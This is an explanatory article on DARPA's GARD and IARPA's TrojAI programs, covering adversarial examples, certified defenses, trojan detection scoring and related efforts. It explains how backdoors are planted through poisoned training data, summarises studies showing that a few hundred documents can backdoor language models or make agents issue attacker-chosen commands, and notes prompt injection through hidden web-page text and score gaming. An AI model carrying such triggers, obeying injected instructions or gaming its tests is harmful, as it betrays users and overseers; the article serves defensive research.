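# DARPA and IARPA programs on AI robustness, assurance and trojan detection

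## What are these programs and how does such a program work?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are United States government agencies that fund outside teams to do research that may well fail. Both have funded programs on the security and reliability of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. Researchers in these programs have studied whether an attacker can fool a model with a doctored input, whether someone can secretly sabotage a model before it reaches its user, and how far anyone can guarantee what a model will do. DARPA has also run a contest in which AI systems looked for flaws in ordinary software and repaired them.

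DARPA dates from 1958 and is part of the Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* lists the internet, stealth and precision-guided missiles among the technologies that DARPA's funding helped develop. IARPA dates from 2007 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It gives its results to the intelligence agencies, which decide what to do with them. It has no operational mission and does not deploy technology itself.

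### The vocabulary

An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often only slightly, so that a normally trained model gets it wrong. A standard example, also given in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is a visually altered stop sign that a person still reads as a stop sign but that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. This attack required no change to the software, because the attacker only needs access to something the camera will see.

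To plant a *trojan*, also called a backdoor, an attacker has to get at the model earlier. A trojan is a hidden behavior deliberately put into the model, and the *trigger* is the input feature that activates it. IARPA's web page on its TrojAI program describes an AI that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice the errors. Ordinary testing also tends to miss a trojan because the model behaves correctly until a tester happens on the trigger.

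According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can insert a trojan by adding doctored examples to the training data, by editing the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) directly or, less commonly, by tampering with the model's architecture. The report also describes *natural trojans*, similar weaknesses that a model learns without anyone planting them. If the cows in its training pictures always stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can try to exploit that shortcut.

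*Assurance* means evidence and argument that a system will behave as its users require under stated conditions. An elevator certificate, for example, rests on load tests, calculations and inspection records, and is valid only up to a stated number of passengers. DARPA built its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program around this idea. DARPA's *ANSR* defines a trustworthy system as one that holds up when its inputs change, behaves predictably against some specification, and comes with a framework that gathers different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.

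A *formal guarantee* is stronger and narrower. It is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property. For example, an engineer can prove that no sequence of button presses will ever make a traffic-light controller give green to both crossing roads, which could not be established by watching the junction for any length of time. Computer scientists call the techniques for this formal methods. In its general call for research ideas, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), DARPA names them as its preferred route to resilient software because they produce evidence that a machine can check. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property, and this is the first difficulty with neural networks, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a stop sign.

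DARPA also uses the word "guarantee" more loosely, in its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) contrasts bridges and jets, which engineers build using mathematics, with chatbots, which may answer a question differently when someone rewords it. AIQ researchers are looking for mathematics that predicts a model's results on new questions from its results on old ones. For single problems, the target is a prediction within 5% of the measured value, which is closer to a forecast with a known error than to the proof about the traffic lights.

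A *neurosymbolic system* combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. For example, a tax app could use a neural network to read the figures from a photographed receipt, then apply the written tax rules to them. If the tax is wrong, an accountant can inspect the rules line by line but can't inspect the network that way. ANSR is based on the hypothesis that these hybrids will handle new situations better and also provide evidence for assurance.

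### What each program is for

The programs have three separate aims, which are easy to confuse because the words "AI", "security" and "trust" appear in nearly all the announcements.

DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) and IARPA's TrojAI are programs to protect AI from attackers. GARD dealt mainly with adversarial examples, though DARPA also wanted defenses against poisoned training data. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), excluded general robustness to noise because an attacker can reliably produce an input so improbable that most models of noise would ignore it. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker who chooses the input. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) opened a newer program that focuses on protecting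 military AI from attackers.

AIQ and ANSR aim to establish what an AI will do, whether or not anyone is attacking it. In AIQ, an average can be the right thing to predict. ANSR also partly addresses attacks, since DARPA wants the program's systems to withstand adversarial changes.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), used AI to protect other software, such as the open-source code that utilities and hospitals rely on. Competitors built *cyber reasoning systems*, software that finds and repairs flaws in other software without human help. Success in AIxCC is not evidence that AI itself has become more secure, because such a system may patch a database program well while the language model inside it remains as easy to deceive as before.

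| Program | Agency | Dates | Question | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GARD | DARPA | Announcement February 2019; 48 months planned from December 2019 | Can defenses protect a model against broad classes of deceptive input? | Planned end, late 2023, has passed; tools public |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Call May 2019; start 2020; extension 2022 | Can software tell whether a finished model hides a trojan, and can anyone remove it? | Concluded; final report January 2026 |
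| ANSR | DARPA | Call June 2022; choice of teams September 2023 | Do hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning make AI that people can assure? | Three phases, the last with a live exercise |
| AIxCC | DARPA, with ARPA-H | 2023 to August 2025 | Can AI find and patch flaws in critical software by itself? | Competition over; open-source release of the systems |
| AIQ | DARPA | Call June 2024; planned start January 2025 | Can mathematics predict what a generative model can and cannot do? | On the planned schedule, second of two phases, to January 2028 |
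| SABER | DARPA | Call March 2025 | How can the military secure AI on the battlefield? | Newest of the six |

The planned dates for GARD and AIQ are based on start dates that DARPA gave bidders for estimating their costs, so the actual dates may differ.

GARD, AIQ and SABER all came from DARPA's Information Innovation Office. DARPA renamed it the Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026 (DARPA, 2026), so older and newer documents use different names for it.

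### How a program runs

A DARPA program manager thinks up a program, sets its milestones and oversees the work, and typically stays at the agency less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. The manager may well leave before the program ends. Hava Siegelmann presented GARD in 2019, but DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists Bruce Draper as project lead. IARPA works in the same way. Its managers serve limited terms, and a typical program lasts three to five years, according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*. The agency will not start a program without what ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* calls "a good idea and an exceptional program manager".

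The idea then needs satisfactory answers to eight questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* begins with "What are you trying to do?", which must be answered without jargon, and goes on to current practice, what is new, who would care, risk, cost and time. The last question is about the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success, and much of a program's later structure follows from the answer.

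The agency then publishes a call for proposals, which both DARPA and IARPA title a Broad Agency Announcement. For GARD, DARPA held a day for prospective bidders on February 6, 2019, posted the call on February 12 and took proposals until April 11. It divided the work into *technical areas*, packages of work that teams bid for separately. One covered theory and defenses and had room for several teams. The other covered the evaluation framework, for which DARPA expected to choose a single team. DARPA didn't let any organization win work in both, because it wanted objective tests and no conflicts of interest. In its 2024 program *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, it likewise barred organizations from both deriving mathematical results and checking them at scale. Both agencies use the word *performers* for the winning teams, which do the research under contract.

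The work runs in phases, each harder than the one before. GARD had a first phase of 12 months and two more of 18 months each, and DARPA's plan moved from single sensors to several sensors and then to mixtures such as audio with video. Each phase had numerical targets. The main one, the Defense Figure of Merit, measures how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defense wins back:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

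Here N is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack without a defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense. If a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack, a defense that raises its accuracy under attack to 34% scores 0.3, the bar for the first phase. The later bars were 0.7 and 0.95, which for this classifier would mean 66% and 86%.

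DARPA's second target compared the new defense with an existing one. If B is the accuracy under attack with the existing defense, the ratio is (M − P) / (B − P). In the last phase DARPA wanted this ratio to be above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. A defense can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so a ratio above 100 is possible only if the existing defense recovers less than 1% of the loss. DARPA was in effect assuming that existing defenses for sound and video were close to useless. It told bidders that it would consider the computation a defense required and the nature of the attack alongside the targets.

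A separate test and evaluation team designs the tests, so that performers do not evaluate their own work. For GARD, the plan was for a Government Evaluator to devise the scenarios and run them on a testbed that a contractor had built. DARPA also warned in the call that teams could game one of the auxiliary measures, the plain difference N − M, by using a weak attack and a weak defense.

IARPA gave TrojAI four lead performers (ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) and four testing partners (the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories). The testers prepared rounds of clean and trojaned models, and the performers submitted detectors. Scores appeared on a public leaderboard, and outsiders could also submit detectors.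 The Johns Hopkins laboratory is also the tester for ANSR. According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the ANSR tests begin in gaming environments and end with an autonomous reconnaissance mission in a live exercise at military facilities.

AIxCC departed from this pattern because it was a prize competition. A public algorithm determined the scores, and the organizers verified the results. After the August 2024 semifinal, finalists had a year to improve their systems before the final. DARPA (2024) required teams to agree to release their systems if they wanted to accept their prizes and compete in the final.

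That condition served *transition*, the handover of results to an agency, company or community that will use them. Both agencies plan for this early. IARPA's method is to involve partners from the intelligence agencies from start to finish. When choosing AIQ teams, DARPA considered bidders' ability to pass on their technology and whether their intellectual property claims would get in the way. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in AIxCC prizes for teams that build their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. TrojAI had open datasets and an open leaderboard from early on, but Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped to engage outside researchers more than they did.

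When a program ends, its funding stops and its staff move to other work. In an archive notice, DARPA describes roughly 250 programs under about 100 managers, with an average length of three to five years, and warns that the staff of a finished program may no longer be available to answer questions. Outsiders then depend on what the teams published. For TrojAI, that includes a final report of some 400 pages, which the performers, the testers and the government team wrote together. For the GARD program, DARPA's *GARD* directs researchers to a testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a dataset of physical adversarial patches, and a set of sample defenses from Google for newcomers to practice on.

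## What did GARD find out about defending models against deceptive inputs?

GARD's researchers proved that certain kinds of attack cannot change a model's answer on certain images. They also proved that a leading method for producing such proofs becomes weaker as images get larger. DARPA had hoped for defenses against broad classes of attack, but GARD produced no general guarantee of that kind. Its most lasting products are probably its testing tools.

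### Why a small change can fool a model

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and labels a picture a stop sign if the total is above zero and a speed limit sign otherwise. An attacker who knows the weights can lower each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change takes 0.01 off the total, so together they take off 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A stop sign picture that scored +6 now scores −4 and is labeled a speed limit sign, although no input has changed by more than 0.01.

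Random noise of the same size shifts the total much less, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical shift is √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.3. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. For a color photograph at the size researchers commonly use, which has 150,528 inputs, the attacker would move the total by about 1,500 and the noise would move it by about 4.

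A neural network behaves roughly linearly over small enough changes to its input. An attacker with access to the network can therefore calculate which way to nudge each pixel to cause an error, whereas only the person who planted a trojan knows its trigger. An attacker without access can often calculate the changes on a similar model and try them on the target. DARPA wanted GARD to cover these "blind" attacks because hiding the model doesn't prevent them.

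### Training for the worst case

The obvious remedy is to show the model such attacks while it is learning. Researchers call this adversarial or robust training, and they write its goal like this:

minimize over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label. θ stands for the model's weights, and L is the loss, a number that gets larger the more wrong the model is. δ is the attacker's change to the picture, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the largest size the defender considers. The "max" selects the most damaging change within that limit. E is the average over the pictures and labels the model might be given. Ordinary training uses the same formula without δ, so it minimizes the average loss only on unaltered pictures.

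For each batch, the training program holds the weights fixed and alters each picture in several small steps that raise the loss, keeping the total change within ε. It then adjusts the weights to do better on the altered pictures. Altering the pictures in ten steps adds roughly ten passes through the network per batch, which makes training slow.

DARPA called the method promising in its 2019 call for proposals and suggested it as the defense that new ones had to beat. But it noted that the method protects only against changes that are small by the measure chosen in advance. A model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone changes a few pixels a lot, as a sticker does. There is also no proof that the small steps find the worst change, so a better attack may succeed within the same limit.

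### Why earlier defenses failed

Many other defenses cleaned up inputs before they reached the model, or tried to detect deceptive ones. Several did well in their inventors' tests but failed against attackers who took the defense into account.

Two defenses against adversarial stickers proved weak once researchers designed attacks to get around them. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes an attack that used a square patch of 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, to cut a classifier's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A defense called local gradients smoothing seemed to help. It dampens areas where the brightness changes abruptly, as it tends to do in a patch optimized to fool a model. Another team then designed an attack with this defense in mind, and accuracy fell to 14%. The same thing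 happened to a defense based on digital watermarking, according to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021).

A defense's score means little unless the tester has seriously tried to break that particular defense. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), tests with attackers who don't adapt to the defense are of very limited use.

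### What DARPA asked for

By 2019, DARPA saw an arms race in which attacks looked easier to invent than defenses, and it wrote that the field was becoming pessimistic. It wanted GARD's teams to work out what makes a model vulnerable and when a defense is possible at all, and to develop defenses that weren't specific to one attack. It also wanted everyone to face the same test scenarios, each with a stated attacker and limits on what the attacker and the defender could do. Some attackers would know every weight in the model and others almost nothing. At least one scenario in each phase had to involve the physical world.

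GARD was to rely only on published attacks, and DARPA told performers not to develop new ones. The team that built the testbed could adapt published attacks to each scenario, which helps. But the rule is still hard to reconcile with the lesson about adaptive attackers, because a defense could pass every official test and then fail against the first attacker who studied it.

### The tools

Two Six Technologies, a contractor in Virginia, built the testbed, Armory, which runs evaluations that a tester sets out in a configuration file. According to *armory-testbed*, Ecosyste.ms' index page for the software, the developers gave all attacks and all defenses a common format, so a tester can swap one attack for another without rewriting the defense. The later version of Armory measures the model's performance on normal data, then on attacked data, then on attacked data with the defense switched on.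 These three measurements are the N, P and M of DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit. DARPA planned to evaluate the teams twice a year, and the developers released an Armory version for the seventh evaluation in 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*.

Armory takes its common format from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defenses. IBM started ART in 2018, according to VentureBeat, and DARPA (2021) wrote that the toolbox began outside GARD, which was helping it to mature. DARPA also lists ART among the things GARD researchers generated, which gives the program too much credit. LF AI, the Linux Foundation body that has hosted ART since July 2020, counts 39 attack modules and 29 defense modules in it. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 interview *How to secure AI systems*, GARD's program manager, Bruce Draper, said that ART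 is for people who build AI systems and Armory is for people who test them.

*APRICOT* (2019) describes a dataset of 1,011 photographs of 60 different adversarial patches, which were printed and placed in ordinary scenes. The patches were designed to make three object-detection models falsely detect objects from ten categories. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added hand-drawn outlines of every patch and used the photographs to test a defense that finds patches and removes them. This test is more realistic than one with digital patches because the printer, lighting and camera angle all affect the result. But the patches in the photographs can't be adapted to a new defense, so a good result shows only that the defense works against patches designed without knowledge of it.

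Google's practice defenses are all known to be broken. Each is based on a common idea, and users practice by finding out why it fails. DARPA published them because researchers often believed a defense would work against many attacks, then found that minor variations defeated it.

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led a GARD team that wanted to defend models using *coherence*, the way things in a real scene fit together. Intel named three kinds: spatial (the parts of a bus are next to each other), temporal (a bus doesn't turn into a bird between two frames of a video) and semantic (a bus is more likely to be on a road than in a kitchen). If a defense checks for coherence, an attacker has to keep the whole scene plausible and not just change one label. That should be harder, though an attacker who knows about the checks can account for them when computing the attack. Intel's announcement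 described plans for the first phase, so it contains no results.

### A defense with a proof

Levine and Feizi tried to avoid the cycle of new attacks defeating new defenses by using a *certified* defense. Such a defense comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind, including attacks not yet invented, can change the model's answer on a given picture. Their acknowledgements cite the number of DARPA's GARD call among their sources of support.

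Levine and Feizi's classifier processes a picture one vertical strip at a time. A neural network receives a single strip, with everything else blanked out, and votes on what the picture shows. The strip then moves one column to the right and the network votes again. The network can abstain when a strip contains too little evidence, and it can vote for several classes if there is strong evidence for each. The class with the most votes wins. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 columns wide, so there are 32 strips (those at the edge wrap around to the other side).

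Now suppose an attacker puts a 5 × 5 patch on the picture, and the strips are 4 columns wide, the width that worked best. Only strips that overlap the patch can be affected, and there are 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. The other 24 strips look exactly as they did before, so the network votes on them exactly as before. At worst, all 8 affected votes had gone to the winner and now go to the runner-up. The winner loses 8, the runner-up gains 8, and the lead shrinks by 16. For a patch m columns wide and strips s columns wide, the answer is therefore safe if

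lead ≥ 2(m + s − 1)

with one more vote needed where a tie would go to the rival.

If 25 strips vote for "ship" and 6 for "plane", even the worst patch can switch only eight votes, which leaves "ship" ahead by 17 to 14. This holds wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever is on it. A vote of 20 to 8 is too close to certify, although perhaps no real patch would succeed. The proof works for any neural network, however fragile, because it depends only on how many votes an attacker can reach.

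On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's classifier was right on 83.82% of pictures without an attack, and both right and certified on 57.58%. The previous certified defense scored 47.8% and 30.3%. On ImageNet, with a 42 × 42 patch, their classifier scored 44.6% and 13.9%.

That 13.9% is almost the same as the 14% that local gradients smoothing had left after the adaptive attack, but it is much more reliable, because no patch of that size can push it lower, while the 14% is only the result of one attack. The defense with the guarantee is less accurate in normal use, where local gradients smoothing scored about 71%. For a classifier that is right 71% of the time normally and never under attack, a defense that guarantees 13.9% scores at least 0.2 on DARPA's own measure, the Defense Figure of Merit. DARPA wanted 0.3 in the first phase.

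The certificate also covers only one square patch of a stated size. An attacker who makes small changes to every pixel alters all the strips at once, and Levine and Feizi found that their classifier was somewhat less accurate under that attack than an undefended one. A certified answer can still be wrong. If the network mistakes a truck for a ship on nearly every strip, the classifier will certify "ship". Levine and Feizi warn that guarantees like theirs could make people overconfident about machine learning in general.

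### Where the proofs run out

For small changes to the whole picture, a widely used certified method is *randomized smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, has the model classify them all and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved how large a change this can withstand. If the winning label gets a share p₁ of the noisy copies, the runner-up gets p₂ and the noise has strength σ, then the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

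r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share to standard deviations on the bell curve, so 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise is 0.25, those shares give an r of 0.32. A defender can only estimate the shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty.

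Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, which also cites the GARD call number, studied whether randomized smoothing could also stop an attacker who changes every pixel a little, like the one who beat the linear classifier. When an attacker spreads a change of length 0.32 evenly over d pixel values, each value moves by 0.32 / √d. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, so the certificate covers changes of up to 0.0058 per value, about one and a half of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. ImageNet pictures have 150,528 values, and with the same vote shares the limit is about a fifth of one step. An ordinary image file can't record a change that small, so for ImageNet the certificate doesn't rule out any attack of this kind that someone could carry out.

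Kumar and colleagues proved that other kinds of noise can't do much better, provided that the noise is independent from one pixel value to the next, with the same symmetric distribution for each, and that the certificate depends only on the two vote shares. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example. If a model's answer depends only on the sum of all the pixel values, independent noise mostly cancels out and changes the sum by about σ√d, while an attacker who moves every value by ε changes it by εd. Once ε is around σ/√d, the attacker's shift is as large as the noise and can change the outcome of the vote. A certificate has to be valid for every model with those vote shares, including this one, so it can't guarantee robustness to larger shifts. Making the noise stronger as pictures grow would restore the guarantee, but it would also obscure the picture.

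A large picture repeats much of its information in neighboring pixels, so a model might tolerate more noise on it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels, and the larger versions got larger certificates. But people usually use larger pictures because the task is harder, as with ImageNet. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certified change per pixel shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts.

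They suggested adapting the noise to each picture as a possible solution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) recounts later work proving that this runs into the same kind of difficulty, and instead smooths lower-dimensional versions of the input. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) and *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also study smoothing, and both acknowledge GARD's support. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits smoothing with the first certificates for ImageNet-scale models, but several of the results it covers point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

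Draper thought in 2023 that the practice of defending models had got ahead of the theory. In his interview with the Open Source Initiative, he compared the field with encryption. Engineers can calculate how much security a longer key adds, but nobody could calculate how much security a defense added to a model.

### What happened to the work

DARPA had kept military systems and data out of GARD, so others had to adapt the results for military use. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which helps the rest of the department adopt AI. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* also reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

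The clearest signs of later use are in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), the CDAO's program for AI testing software. IBM Research built HEART for the program, packaging selected ART tools to work with JATIC's other software. A 2025 talk, *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, gives drones and surveillance as the intended uses. Two Six Technologies rewrote Armory as a simpler library and archived the original. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* lists an Army contract for JATIC as well as the DARPA contract.

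Public interest in the new library looks modest. Ecosyste.ms recorded 61 downloads in one month, although such counts can miss copies inside government networks. ART has attracted more interest, and its developers were still changing the code in January 2025, according to Trusted-AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. This is evidence that GARD's testing tools found users, but not that any military system in service runs a GARD defense.

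### How robust are models now?

Attackers can still fool vision models, and robust training reduces the problem without removing it. *ARMOR++* (2026), which describes an attack and is unrelated to Armory, includes a test on a detector of AI-generated images. The researchers had retrained the detector to resist changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value. A strong standard attack then fooled it in 6.1% of cases, while the new attack fooled it in 19.8%. The researchers hadn't tuned the new attack to the defense, so a determined attacker might do better. The test covered only one kind of detector and one dataset, but it illustrates the old problem that a model's apparent safety depends on the attack used to test it.

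Language models raise a further difficulty, because there is no natural ε for text. An attacker doesn't need to make a small change and can instead hide a paragraph of instructions in a web page that the model will read. Defenders have still carried over the idea of training against attacks. *WARD* (2026) presents a guard model that screens web pages for AI agents and is trained against attacks that adapt to it. In the developers' own tests, the guard caught nearly all malicious pages, even when they contained text meant to fool it. This is a good result, but like all such results, it holds for the attacks tested and doesn't prove that the guard will catch others.

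GARD lived up to the word "guaranteeing" in its name only in a very limited sense. Its researchers could guarantee a model's answer for an individual picture, against one kind of attack, up to a stated size. For the 42 × 42 patch on ImageNet, they could guarantee a correct answer for about one picture in seven. DARPA's summary of GARD gives no scores against the program's numerical targets.

Before the program ended, Draper had stopped talking about guarantees and told the Open Source Initiative that he didn't think anyone could find "one defense that will be perfect forever". He hoped instead that developers everywhere would build on ART, so that when a new attack appeared, someone would write a defense and everyone else could download it.

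## How did TrojAI test whether a detector works?

TrojAI's testers trained thousands of models and put trojans in about half of them. Each team's detector examined one model at a time and estimated the probability that it contained a trojan. The official tests ran on government computers and used models that the detector's developers had never seen.

### The buyer's problem

In the program's threat model (its assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can do), someone else has already trained the model, and the buyer must decide whether to trust the finished product. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals it issued with IARPA, gives the example of a self-driving car. An attacker who has added a few doctored pictures to the training data can make the car run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign.

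The buyer can read the model's weights, architecture and source code, and can run it on any input. The buyer may also have a few examples of normal input, but has no training data, no record of the training, no input known to contain the trigger and no clean copy of the model. The Army Research Office excluded detectors that needed anything the buyer lacks, relied on a person to make the final judgment, or simply tried every possible trigger.

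These assumptions leave out people who only rent access to a model over the internet, because they never get its weights. Reese and colleagues also exclude trojans that an attacker builds into the model's architecture, because a buyer can compare the architecture with published designs and ask about any differences.

### Why the program didn't search the training data

The buyer doesn't have the training data, so they can't use a detector that searches it for poisoned examples. Even a developer who has the data may struggle to check it, because modern datasets can contain a billion items from many sources, too many to clean or monitor. Developers also often adapt a model that someone else has published, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI did a little work on finding poisoned data, although this was outside the original scope. They conclude that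 good security needs defenses at every stage, so they don't regard inspecting the finished model as a substitute for checking the data.

Newer evidence suggests that training data is even harder to check for poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In every size of model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trojan, but 100 were not, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token (a word or piece of a word)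 in 600,000, so spot checks would almost certainly miss them.

That experiment used a simple trojan that made the model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could plant a complex behavior in a frontier model, which would be much larger than any model in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also tested a trojan that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

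In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behavior, in which an AI agent issues a harmful command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used in the first stage of training and kept all later training data clean. The trojan survived the later training, and the model's scores on ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. Their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts with one type of trigger, but on only about 10% with another. The attack still had some success when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents.

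A buyer therefore has good reason to want the finished model tested. But TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that putting trojans into models was relatively easy and detecting them could be harder, especially in larger models.

### How an evaluation worked

NIST ran the evaluations. For the first round, in 2020, the test team prepared 1,200 image classifiers. It published 1,000 as a training set, with labels showing which had trojans, so that performers could develop their detectors. It kept back 100 as a test set and another 100 as a *holdout set* for a later check. Over the whole program, which moved on to other kinds of models, the testers prepared 19,264 models for these rounds.

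A performer packaged its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. As NIST's *Submission* explains, the test server checked for new files every few minutes. It copied the container to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no network connection and ran the detector once for each hidden model. Each time, the detector had to estimate the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model contained a trojan. If it crashed or ran out of time, NIST entered 0.5 for the missing answers.

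NIST's *System Architecture* gives a 36-hour time limit for the whole hidden set. Teams could first check whether their containers ran by trying them on a second server, which had a small public dataset and a 30-minute limit. In the official runs, NIST suppressed the detector's log output because a program could otherwise have used it to leak hidden data. NIST then posted the score on the public leaderboard. Every team had to name a contact at an institution, since NIST was running unchecked code on government machines.

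*Sequestered evaluation* means testing programs on data that their developers never see. Each score still gives them a little information about it. TrojAI teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, and a team that kept only the changes that improved its score would gradually tune its detector to the test set. The holdout set was there to catch this. A separate trojan detection contest was stricter, allowing each team five submissions in total on the test set, according to its *FAQ*.

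### The two scores

For each model, a detector reports a probability p that the model contains a trojan. NIST's first main score, *cross-entropy*, penalizes each answer by −ln(p) if the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean.

| Model | Detector's answer | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trojaned | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Trojaned | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Clean | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The score is the average penalty, here about 0.48. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. Most of this detector's penalty comes from the clean model for which it output 0.7.

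The other score, *ROC-AUC*, depends only on the order of the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has four such pairs. The detector ranks three correctly, but in the fourth it gave the trojaned model 0.6 and the clean one 0.7, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The U.S. Army Research Office chose cross-entropy in 2019 partly because a detector gets its best expected score by reporting accurate probabilities. A detector that is right 70% of the time when it answers 0.7 can't improve its expected score by answering 0.6 or 0.9. Machine learning researchers also knew the measure well from training models. The goal for each stage was to halve the cross-entropy of guessing, which for an even mix of clean and trojaned models meant reducing it from 0.693 to about 0.347.

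Early detectors were often on the correct side of 0.5 but gave poor probabilities. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For a clean model, an answer of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and an answer of 1.0 gives an infinite loss, although a buyer who rejects every model above 0.5 would wrongly reject the model in both cases. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid answers close to 0 or 1.

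In the first round, some detectors ranked the models well but still missed the cross-entropy target. Five detectors from four teams met the target on the test set, and NIST then ran them on the holdout set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists three that met it again, the best with a score of 0.22. The other two missed it with scores of 0.40 and 0.41, although both had a ROC-AUC of about 0.89. They may have been slightly overfitted to the test set, or they may have missed by chance, since the holdout set had only 100 models and NIST gave 95% confidence intervals of about 0.12 for their cross-entropy scores.

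The program later made ROC-AUC its main score, to measure how well a detector separates trojaned models from clean ones without penalizing it for badly calibrated probabilities. This was reasonable for comparing research methods, but ROC-AUC doesn't give a buyer a cutoff for rejecting models. If a detector assigns trojan probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 to two trojaned models and 0.2 and 0.1 to two clean ones, its ROC-AUC is a perfect 1, yet a buyer who rejects only models above 0.5 would accept both trojaned models. Choosing a better cutoff requires examples of similar models already known to be trojaned or clean.

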